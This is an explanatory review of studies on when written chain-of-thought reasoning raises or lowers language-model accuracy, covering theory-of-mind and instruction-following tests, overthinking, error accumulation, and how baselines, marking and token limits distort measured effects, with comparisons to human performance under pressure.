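Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In a typical test question, people move an object while others are out of the room, and the test-taker must say where one person thinks another believes the object is. These questions look like puzzles with exact steps, so one would expect reasoning to help.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three such tests. The Qwen3 models give the fairest comparison, because a user can switch their reasoning on and off without changing the model.

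| Percent correct | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM (beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels deep) | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO (states of mind in conversations) | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| ToMBench (a broad mix of beliefs, wishes and emotions) | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy in three of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. On the hardest test, it lowered the small model's accuracy and raised the large model's.

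OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with an adjustable level of effort, scored 83.8 percent on HiToM at the lowest level and 69.3 percent at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation is harmful on complex questions of this kind. They also found that wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, were mostly very long. The most common length was 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

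A limit on response length may explain part of this. The researchers generally limited each response to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. A model that reached the limit before answering would have been marked wrong. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, it could account for some of that loss too.

Another of their experiments is compatible with both explanations. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after a set number of tokens and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent. Without the limit, the model may have reasoned its way from correct answers to wrong ones, or it may have run out of space before answering. Counting the responses that contained no answer would help settle this.

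Ordinary models also scored higher when prompted to think step by step, which produced shorter reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5 to 72.3 percent on HiToM. Reasoning itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause of lower accuracy on these questions. In a smaller check on 21 stories, *OmniToM* (2026) found that reasoning made almost no difference to how accurately models labelled characters' beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.0 percent without reasoning and 92.9 percent with it, and GPT-5 scored about the same at low and medium reasoning effort.

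### Following exact instructions

Many users ask a model to follow instructions about form, such as writing 100 words with no commas, rather than to solve a problem. IFEval, a standard test of how well models follow such instructions, has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that 13 of 14 models followed such rules less well when they reasoned first. The losses varied widely. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6 to 90.2. On a second test with more complicated instructions, every model did worse with reasoning, though DeepSeek-V3 lost only a tenth of a point.

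Li and colleagues read the responses to see what reasoning had changed. With reasoning, models were better at meeting some precise requirements, such as producing valid computer formats or using the letter q six times. But they more often added content that the instructions ruled out, such as an explanation in a response that was supposed to contain only a quotation, or English in one that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

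Those experiments mostly compared different prompts, and a prompt that asks for reasoning gives the model an extra instruction to follow. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the prompts identical and switching the models' built-in reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, five Qwen3 models did slightly worse, by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Of four Hunyuan models, three did slightly better and one stayed the same.

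A small average change can come from larger gains and losses that partly cancel out. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen3 models changed the result from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, on 10 to 20 percent of prompts. Pass rates rose about 5 points for rules that required planning, such as hitting a word count or coordinating parts of a response. They fell 8.5 points for rules about exact form, such as avoiding commas.

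Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the Qwen3 models were bound to show the split. The Hunyuan models are the real test, and all four showed the same split, improving by 11 to 20 points on the planning rules and getting worse by 5 to 10 points on the exact-form rules.

Much of the accuracy loss on tasks that require an exact form seems to come from longer answers, since every extra sentence is another chance to break a rule such as "use no commas." When Qwen3's answers were of similar length with and without reasoning, the loss was only about 2 points. That estimate may be too low, because it leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most. For someone who needs an answer without commas, a stray comma is a failure whether it came from poor control or from a longer answer.

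Results on tasks that involve single letters are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes, while Gemma4-31B did equally well with or without reasoning on several letter tasks where it made almost no mistakes. A model that is nearly always right has little to gain from reasoning, and each extra line can introduce an error.

The rule that reasoning helps with computation and hurts with recognition can't predict much if researchers classify a task only after they have seen the result. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) proposes roughly this rule. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on four of its six tests but lost on LogiQA2, which it classes as a pattern-matching task. But LogiQA2 consists of questions about logic, one of the three areas where Sprague and colleagues found clear gains from reasoning.

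### Simple questions on current models

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November. It tests models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model's main score is the chance that it answers all four correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

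This score magnifies small differences. If a model got each answer right 99 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete a group with probability

$$0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$$

At 97 percent accuracy per answer, the figure would be 0.61. A 2-point difference in ordinary accuracy can therefore produce a 24-point difference in the main score, so the numbers below are not comparable with those in the earlier studies.

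More reasoning usually raised the score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 35.3 percent at low effort to 67.6 percent at its highest effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0 percent with no reasoning and 44.7 percent at high effort, and most of that gain came with low effort. A few models, including Gemini 4 Neon, did about equally well at low and high effort.

The benefit depended on the type of question. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on questions about mathematics and following procedures, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual questions. Jin and colleagues found a similar split in older models, except that extra reasoning lowered those models' accuracy on visual questions. The comparison isn't exact, because most of the newer models reason a little even at low effort.

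The choice of questions also affects the result. Each question was one that at least one model from a panel of mid-2026 systems answered incorrectly at least once in four attempts. If those models were reasoning when they failed, the selection would favour questions on which reasoning doesn't help. Reasoning still helped a great deal, which makes the gains more convincing.

Some of the remaining mistakes resemble older failures, such as GPT-4o's trouble with the vehicles, where it followed a plausible rule and missed the exceptions. In 8 percent of wrong answers, a model overlooked a detail that the researchers had changed, and either gave the answer to a familiar riddle or accepted a false premise. The smallest models also made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

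Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models have trouble with different questions. People did worst on mathematics and procedures and best on visual perception, while the models did the reverse. This doesn't contradict Liu's results, because it concerns how hard the questions are, not how reasoning affects accuracy. But it is another reason not to expect models to share human weaknesses.

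The exam also cannot show whether the 2024 accuracy losses persist, because it has no face-matching task and only 16 questions on finding a rule from a few examples, the category closest to grammar learning.

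## Why does written reasoning hurt, and are the reasons the same in people and models?

Researchers have proposed at least five ways in which writing out steps could make a model's answer worse. Two of them, the limits of language and a preference for simple rules, closely resemble explanations from the experiments on people. The other three involve what happens as a text gets longer. The main explanations for athletes' failures, anxiety and the break-up of a practised movement, don't seem to apply to models. Most of the evidence on models comes from small open ones, because researchers can interrupt their reasoning and inspect their internal activity.

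### Why writing helps at all

Some problems consist of steps that depend on one another. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups 50 times. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through every swap in order. A transformer uses a fixed number of layers to compute each token, so if it has to answer at once, it will fail when the series of swaps is long enough. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it gets a full pass through the layers for every new position. A model with 60 layers that writes 100 tokens can do up to 6,000 layers of computation in sequence, as long as it writes down the results that later steps need.

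*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a version of this. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can solve only problems that a shallow circuit can solve. A shallow circuit is a network of logic gates whose longest chain doesn't grow with the input. With $T$ written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. But the number of steps has to grow with the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little, while a number proportional to the length itself adds much more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means roughly 10 steps versus 1,000.

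These theorems describe what some transformer could do, but a trained model may do much worse. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested for the same pattern in three open models from 2024. On two sets of mathematics problems, written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell as problems required more steps that depended on earlier ones. With it, accuracy stayed about level.

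In Kurtulush's tests, written reasoning did not lower scores on general knowledge or school science, where the change ranged from nothing to a gain of 4.6 points. Kurtulush had also expected harm on questions that need few steps, because the extra text would add noise. After a correction to the scoring, the only remaining loss was on a programming test, where the smallest model's score fell by 28.7 points and the largest model's rose by 23.2. Extra text is therefore not harmful in itself, and an explanation has to account for why the harm appears only on some tasks.

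### Do words carry too little?

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

The model's internal state at each token is a list of thousands of numbers, which can hold far more information than a single token of text. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of such a list as $d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is how many of the numbers can usefully vary and $B$ is how many values of each one a reader could tell apart. With 4,000 usable numbers and two values for each, the capacity is 4,000 bits, equivalent to about 240 tokens of text.

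Each word a model writes leaves out most of what the model has just computed. Some of what is left out remains available, because the model can still look up its internal activity at earlier tokens. But a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through the written word.

There is only weak evidence that models become more accurate when they reason in lists of numbers instead of words, as they should if this were the main reason that written reasoning does harm. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes models that replaced each written intermediate result in a multiplication with a single unwritten token. The models kept most of their accuracy while using less space, but they did worse on another task in which the tokens had to store larger numbers. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), the best results came from a model that had trained with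 continuous, unwritten reasoning but wrote ordinary text when tested. The paper also cites a proof that continuous reasoning can solve a problem about routes through a network in about $n$ steps, while reasoning in words needs about $n^2$. Words therefore do limit models on some problems, but the effect may be extra steps rather than wrong answers.

A limit on how many bits text can carry also doesn't explain why models got worse at matching faces when they reasoned first. Picking one of five candidates takes only 2.3 bits, and a paragraph can hold hundreds. The more likely cause is a lack of vocabulary, since English has few words for the small differences between two similar noses. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler gave nearly the same explanation for the witnesses who described a bank robber, so the analogy between people and models holds well here.

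Unlike a witness, the model still has the picture, so a poor description can mislead it only if it relies more on the description than on the picture. Models sometimes do this, like the one that described a cave in a blank image.

### Rules that miss the exceptions

Another proposal is that written reasoning favours a simple general rule, even when the rule has exceptions. In the vehicle experiments, a one-sentence rule about climate gave the right category for about eight vehicles in ten, but writing down the exceptions would mean listing individual colours or licence plates. Written explanations usually give a general reason, and models learn to write from such explanations, so they may also favour general rules.

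People and models are most alike here, because people who explained each vehicle and models that reasoned about each one made the same kind of mistake on nearly the same task. In both cases, the harm depended on what the reasoning was about. Explaining shifted people's attention from the colours to the climate clues, and Liu and colleagues' hint about the licence plate eliminated GPT-4o's loss in performance.

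The evidence is still limited to three models released in 2024. Climate and plate also differ in more than simplicity. A model that answers directly may be matching the plate to an earlier line of the conversation, which transformers do easily, and reasoning may interfere with that match. An experiment could separate these explanations by interrupting the reasoning at several points and asking for the category each time. If the model's answers changed from right to wrong just after the climate rule appeared in its reasoning, the rule would be the likely cause.

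*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* offers some indirect support from small models. On its test of logical arguments, ordinary models skipped necessary steps in 34 percent of responses and reasoning models in 20 percent, yet the ordinary models scored higher, at 58.4 percent versus 54.1 percent. The shortcuts apparently worked, but the two groups had different training, so the result doesn't show that writing out the steps lowered the reasoning models' score.

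### Errors that add up

If a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through 20 steps is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), this formula assumes that errors are independent and that the answer is right only if every step is. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. The number is about 34 at 98 percent accuracy per step, 69 at 99 percent, and nearly 700 at 99.9 percent. When a model is already reliable, small improvements in accuracy therefore greatly increase the number of steps it can complete.

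Self-correction changes the result considerably. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, small reasoning models reached the right answer on mathematics problems in 40.8 percent of responses with a detected reasoning flaw, and small ordinary models did so in 17.8 percent. If 33 of every 100 chains contain an error, these rates would raise correct answers from 67 to about 80 for reasoning models and 73 for ordinary ones. Voting helps more. If a model does each step three times and takes the majority answer, and its errors are independent, the error rate per step falls from 2 percent to about 0.12 percent, and the chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises to 98 percent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting on every step to complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake.

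Checking can also do damage. If the reasoning model above also overturned a fifth of its correct chains, it would lose about 13 correct answers, nearly as many as it had gained from repairs.

Real errors are not independent, either. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, asked models to solve puzzles by finding a series of moves that turned one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of the 10-move puzzles. If its error rate per move had stayed constant, it would have solved 47 percent of the 30-move puzzles, but it solved 34 percent. Guo and colleagues think that a model gradually loses track of the arrangement as the text grows. Longer puzzles are also harder to plan, though, which could produce the same drop.

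Sinha and colleagues avoided the planning problem by telling the model exactly what to do. They gave it a list of words, each with a number, and on every turn it had to add the number for a given word to a running total. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error when it answered directly. The researchers then edited the conversation to make more of the model's earlier answers wrong, and the more errors the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

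The same study is evidence against accumulated errors as a general explanation for why written reasoning hurts. Reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes in the conversation and could carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. A model that answers directly still has to do the same work internally, and it does much worse on long tasks. Accumulated errors can therefore explain a loss only on questions the model could have answered without writing out the steps.

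People can also make one mistake after another, but Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task as they repeat it, whereas the models' error rate rose. People and models are more alike when they check reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people and six models looked for mistakes in reasoning about a picture, and both had the most trouble noticing that a step was missing. A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because it isn't on the page, so the reader has to think of it first.

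Finding a mistake also does not ensure that a model can fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four open models, all small by current standards, corrected fewer than 40 percent of their errors even when they had the error's location.

### Reasoning past the right answer

A model may also reach the right answer, keep reasoning, and end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each line, made it answer immediately, and looked for the first point at which its answer was right.

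| Percent correct | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

The last column can't be lower than the one before it, because the researchers used the answer key to choose when to stop. It also counts lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and a model that guessed afresh at just five points would hit the right answer at least once with probability

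$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$$

Lucky guessing is a much less likely explanation on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The 2025 exam has only 30 questions, so the percentages are rough, but the models seem to have abandoned some correct answers. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues also found more harmful overthinking on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what we would expect if lucky guesses were the cause.

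Another model classified most of the mistakes that overturned correct answers on those image tests as faulty logic or misreadings of the picture, and few as arithmetic errors. In one example, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrongly concluded that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the loss more carefully. They collected 16 chains of thought per question from each of six open models and sampled 16 answers, instead of one, at every stopping point. On average, accuracy at the end of a chain was 9.03 points below its measured peak, and 64 percent of the reasoning came after that peak.

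The best stopping point is picked in hindsight, so some of the 9.03 points probably comes from choosing the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true chance of being right stays at 50 percent throughout a chain. With 16 answers at each of about 30 stopping points, the highest measured accuracy would typically be around 75 percent by chance, and the end would seem 25 points worse. The average bias must be much smaller than that, because there is less noise when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

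A different calculation in the same study is more informative. Guan and colleagues worked out how accurate the models could be if a perfect guide decided when to stop them:

| What the guide can choose | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (full reasoning every time) | 72.3% |
| No reasoning or full reasoning, for each question | about 73% |
| A length limit for each question | about 76% |
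| A stopping point for each separate chain | about 81% |

Choosing perfectly which questions to answer directly would have raised the models' scores by less than one point. So either few of the mathematics, science and programming questions are better answered without any reasoning, or reasoning lowers the scores on those questions only slightly. Nearly all the potential gain comes from stopping the reasoning partway. Setting the best length limit for each question would add three or four points to the score for full reasoning, and choosing a separate stopping point for each chain would add about five more.

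In practice, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping a model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps, and average accuracy on the image tests fell from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. Stopping after two unchanged steps lowered it to 63.2 percent. The model's internal activity may be a better guide to when to stop. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes studies in which researchers could tell from this activity whether a model's answer was correct. It also describes a study in which models that reconsidered an answer mostly confirmed it, so rechecking may seldom change the answer.

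The nearest human counterpart is the claim that careful thought leads people to worse choices, but it has replicated poorly. For a better comparison, researchers could ask people to commit to an answer every minute while working on a hard problem, and measure how often they, too, give up a correct one.

### How much reasoning is best?

Long chains of thought are often wrong, but that doesn't show that length causes the errors. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) points out that models write more on harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing several chains for the same question. The longest were 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than randomly chosen ones. Still, a model that has made a mistake may write more because it is stuck. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that wrong chains contained more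 unproductive self-reflection than correct chains of similar length, which suggests that such reflection matters more than length.

Experiments that set the length directly are better evidence. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) used 115 questions on which large models had done worse than small ones. Four larger models got 40.2 percent right with ordinary prompts. When they were limited to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading questions, their accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points. They also did better with brief reasoning than when asked for only the answer.

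The 26.3-point gain is probably an overestimate. Hakim chose the questions because large models had failed them, and some of those failures would have been chance errors that any new prompt might fix. The comparison between brief reasoning and answers alone suffers less from this, since both used new prompts. But the "answer only" responses had a median length of 57 tokens, against 78 for the brief ones, so the models were still writing more than a bare answer.

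*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) found the same pattern without selecting questions this way. Two Qwen2.5 models had to choose one of a few software functions and fill in its inputs, for example to look up the weather at given coordinates.

| Percent correct | No reasoning | Up to 32 tokens | Up to 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.0 | 64.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 82.5 | 18.0 |

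Brief reasoning helped mainly because the model used it to choose a function. The smaller model chose the wrong function from the list in 30.5 percent of tasks with no reasoning, 1.5 percent with up to 32 tokens of reasoning, and 28 percent with up to 256. With the longer limit, it also invented functions that weren't on the list, including one for photosynthesis in response to a question about the weather.

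The collapse at 256 tokens may be due more to a small model's failure to stop than to reasoning itself. The 1.5B model never finished before the limit, so it kept writing long after the output stopped being useful. Phi-3-mini, a small model that usually did finish, was also most accurate with 32 tokens, but it never scored lower than it did without reasoning.

Short reasoning lowers accuracy on harder problems. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), researchers asked models to reason in bullet points, in numbers only, in Chinese and in several other ways. On mathematics problems, accuracy depended mainly on how much the models wrote, and shorter chains were less accurate. Each problem seemed to need a minimum number of tokens. A 32-token limit suits Qi's tasks because choosing between four functions needs very few tokens, but it would be too short for a long calculation.

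### Losing sight of the question

For each token it writes, a transformer assigns weights to all the earlier tokens that determine how much it draws on each. In each attention unit, these weights add up to one. As the model writes more reasoning, that reasoning can take up more of the total and leave less for the user's instruction. This might explain why reasoning models put commas in answers when told not to use any.

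Li and colleagues measured how much weight models gave to the words that stated such rules. The weight was usually lower when the model reasoned first, and it fell most where reasoning had caused the model to break a rule. But the length of the reasoning was not meaningfully related to how well the models followed instructions, which is odd if competition for attention is the cause.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found the opposite about length. When a small model (1.5 billion parameters) was about to stop reasoning and researchers made it continue, it followed instructions less well. The results might disagree because forcing a model to continue differs from letting it stop on its own, and a model this small may handle the interruption badly.

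In tasks with images, *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning reduced a model's attention to the picture but increased its attention to the instruction. Li and colleagues found less attention to the instruction, but they used only text, so both results could be right. Still, it is too simple to say that long reasoning distracts a model from the instruction. Attention weights are indirect evidence, because a model can give a word little weight in one layer after picking up the information it needed from that word several layers earlier. A stronger test would be to restore the lost attention and check whether the mistakes went away.

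This cause is less alike in people and models than the shared word "attention" suggests. A golfer who watches the club has less attention left for the hole, but a large model has many attention units, and some can process the instruction while others process the reasoning. The content of the reasoning offers a closer parallel, because the golfers and witnesses in the earlier experiments also did worse when instructions made them focus on something unhelpful.

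### Human causes that models lack

Worry is a leading explanation for why people fail at hard mental arithmetic under pressure. In models, written reasoning lowered some scores even though none of the experiments described here offered a reward or threatened a penalty, so those losses don't require anything like anxiety.

People and models differ even more clearly in working memory, since explicit rules use it up in a golfer and written steps add to it in a model. A fairer comparison would be with a person doing long multiplication on paper, who also benefits from writing out the steps. Notes would be of little use in many of the tasks on which people did worse, such as putting a golf ball or recognising a face.

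A model runs through the same layers for every token, whether it is reasoning or answering, so an instruction to reason in writing doesn't break up a practised routine the way a golf stroke can be split into units. The same formula still describes both cases, since a stroke with more units and a chain of thought with more steps both have more places to go wrong.

Remedies are therefore unlikely to carry over between people and models. Counting backwards helped trained putters under pressure, but a model that counted backwards in its chain of thought would only add irrelevant text between the question and the answer. Voting on every step works for a model because it can repeat a step from the same starting point, but a golfer gets only one attempt at each putt.

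## How much of a measured loss comes from the comparison itself?

Several reported losses from written reasoning disappear or turn into gains when researchers change the comparison. These losses usually result from how researchers obtain the direct answers, how strictly they mark them, or how much they let the model write. Some losses remain after researchers correct for these problems, including GPT-4o's loss on artificial grammars.

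### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Researchers measure what a chain of thought adds by comparing it with direct answers. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons of this kind. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" answer as well. If the model did so, the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

They then gave 29 open models school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500), and logic and language tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each model answered every question in three ways: with a chain of thought, with a direct answer when asked for one, and with a direct answer when forced to give one. To force an answer, the researchers opened the final-answer box for the model and stopped it after 16 more tokens.

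One problem required dividing 10 by 2/3. When the researchers asked a Qwen model for only the final answer, it wrote 84 tokens, including an explanation of how to divide by a fraction. When they forced the answer, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which got no credit even though it equals the right answer, 15. With a chain of thought, it wrote 218 tokens and got the problem right.

On average, 43 percent of requested answers to each set of mathematics problems were longer than 16 tokens, as were 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. On the school problems, the share ranged from none to all of a model's answers. Another model checked a sample of answers and found a genuine step towards the solution in about two-thirds of the long ones on mathematics and 44 percent of the long ones on BIG-Bench Hard. Almost no short answers contained one. Models still gave long answers a third of the time on the school problems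 when told not to show working "under any circumstances".

The clearest example is Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba and the most accurate in the study, which attempted 398 competition problems with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the answer, it still answered at length 79 percent of the time. A chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with that condition, and by 16.0 points compared with being forced to give only the answer. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that the model barely needs to reason in writing.

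Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as a chain of thought, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Let $C$ be accuracy with a chain of thought, $F$ accuracy with forced answers, $R$ accuracy with requested answers, and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. Then

$$R = wC + (1-w)F$$

and subtracting both sides from $C$ gives

$$C - R = (1-w)(C-F)$$

For Qwen4-Max, the right-hand side is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4 points. The measured value was 2.7 points, so long answers account for nearly all of the 13.3-point difference between the two gains.

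Rewording the request tests this more directly, because it changes how often the same model reasons. The researchers tried four wordings on the mathematics problems. In every model whose share of long answers varied by at least 20 percentage points between wordings, requested accuracy rose with that share, while forced accuracy hardly changed.

### Which way the bias runs

When a model asked for direct answers reasons in some of them anyway, the comparison understates both the benefit and the harm of a chain of thought. If written reasoning lowered a model's score by 10 points, but 79 percent of its direct answers also contained reasoning, the measured loss would be only 2.1 points. The formula multiplies the true effect by $1-w$, which can't be negative, so reasoning that appears at random in the direct answers can't turn a gain into a loss.

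In this study, though, models were more likely to answer at length on harder questions. A model that reasons only where it helps can do better than one that always reasons, and comparing the two then makes chain of thought appear harmful.

Suppose a test has 60 hard questions, on which reasoning raises accuracy from 20 to 80 percent, and 40 easy ones, on which it lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 percent. The model would get 50 right if forced to answer without reasoning and 84 if it always reasoned. If it were only requested to give an answer, and reasoned on just the hard questions, it would get 86. Always reasoning would therefore gain 34 points over forced answers but lose 2 points to requested answers. The 2-point loss matters to someone choosing between requesting an answer and requesting a chain of thought, but it comes entirely from the easy questions.

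Changing the baseline also reversed which of two models gained more from a chain of thought in about one pair in five. On MATH-500, models that were more accurate to begin with gained much more from reasoning when the baseline used forced answers, but this pattern almost vanished when it used requested answers. Claims that stronger models no longer benefit from a chain of thought may therefore partly reflect how often those models reason unprompted.

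Ariel and colleagues also tested five-shot prompting, in which the model sees five example questions before the real one, here with answers but no working. On the school problems, these examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average in the requested condition and raised it by 2.87 points in the forced condition.

In the requested condition, the examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning. They cut the share of long answers from 43.7 to 4.0 percent, so the models lost whatever benefit that reasoning had given them. In the forced condition, the models had no reasoning to lose, and the examples helped a little. The models likely copied the short style of the examples, but someone who saw only the requested result might conclude that examples confuse models at arithmetic.

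Experiments on people have a similar problem. A golfer who putts "normally" may already be monitoring the stroke, just as a model may reason without being asked to. The dual-task condition is the closest equivalent to forcing a model to answer directly, because it occupies some of the attention that the golfer could give to the stroke. In the 2002 golf experiment, the measured loss from skill-focused attention was larger against the dual-task condition than against practice putts. This is weak evidence, though, because the practice putts always came at the same point in the session.

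### Where the correction fails

The $(1-w)$ correction is useful because it needs only the lengths of the answers. Ariel and colleagues tested it by ranking models by their gain over forced answers, then counting the pairs of models whose order differed in the ranking by requested answers.

| Questions and marking | Pairs in a different order | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, strict | 84 of 406 | 24 |
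| GSM8K, strict | 83 of 406 | 48 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 68 of 378 | 70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, lenient | 85 of 378 | 47 |
| HotpotQA, lenient | 84 of 406 | 88 |

It failed on HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Answers are often long names, so they can exceed 16 tokens without any reasoning. A chain of thought also added less than a point for the typical model, so there was little for the correction to explain. On BIG-Bench Hard, it failed under strict marking because many short answers lost credit for leaving out the required box.

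Forcing an answer can also change more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely answered MATH-500 questions at length, yet it got 50.7 percent right when the researchers started its answer for it and 36.2 percent when they only asked for one, even though it had less room to write in the first case. Ariel and colleagues say that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, and a team that plans to use requested answers should use those as its baseline.

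### Right answers in the wrong form

Strict marking accepts an answer only in the prescribed form, while lenient marking accepts the right answer anywhere in the response. On BIG-Bench Hard, the typical model in the panel gained 11.8 points from a chain of thought over requested answers under strict marking and 20.5 under lenient marking, so strict marking understated the benefit by almost half.

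Strict marking can also make reasoning look far more valuable than it is. When asked for direct answers to school problems, a larger Qwen model usually gave a bare number without the required box. Its direct answers scored 11.4 percent under strict marking and 40.2 percent under lenient marking.

Strict marking also explains most of the apparent gain from five-shot prompting on BIG-Bench Hard. In the requested condition, the five examples added 21.72 points under strict marking but only 1.42 under lenient marking, because they mostly taught the models to put their answers in the box.

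A lenient marker can accept wrong answers, so three of the researchers read a sample of responses that the strict marker had rejected and the lenient one had accepted. They judged 98.1 percent of these responses correct.

### Answers that run out of room

A reasoning model's response usually counts as wrong if it reaches the token limit before finishing. Ariel and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning of eight open models and gave each up to 30,720 tokens per question. On MATH-500, the models averaged 85.5 percent, compared with 53.3 percent when asked to answer directly. If the researchers had cut off the reasoning at 3,072 tokens, the limit they used for prompted chains of thought, the average would have been 51.7 percent, turning a 32-point gain into a loss of nearly 2 points.

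Even the larger limit cut off 12.8 percent of the responses on MATH-500. Built-in reasoning scored below the 90.2 percent reached with a prompted chain of thought, mainly because some models had many unfinished responses.

Token limits were also at the centre of a dispute in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and reported that their accuracy collapsed. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with $N$ disks takes at least

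$$2^N - 1$$

moves. Eight disks need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. Even at five tokens per move, the 15-disk solution would take more than 160,000 tokens to write.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that a model could understand the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and still fail to list every move. It reported that when several models were asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, their accuracy was very high and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. It described these tests as preliminary. Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves, and models have probably seen this one many times because it is a standard programming exercise.

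The original team replied that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, when the list of moves still fitted easily within the token limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves. The team also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. A follow-up, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), used at most eight disks and allowed 30,000 tokens. It reported that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

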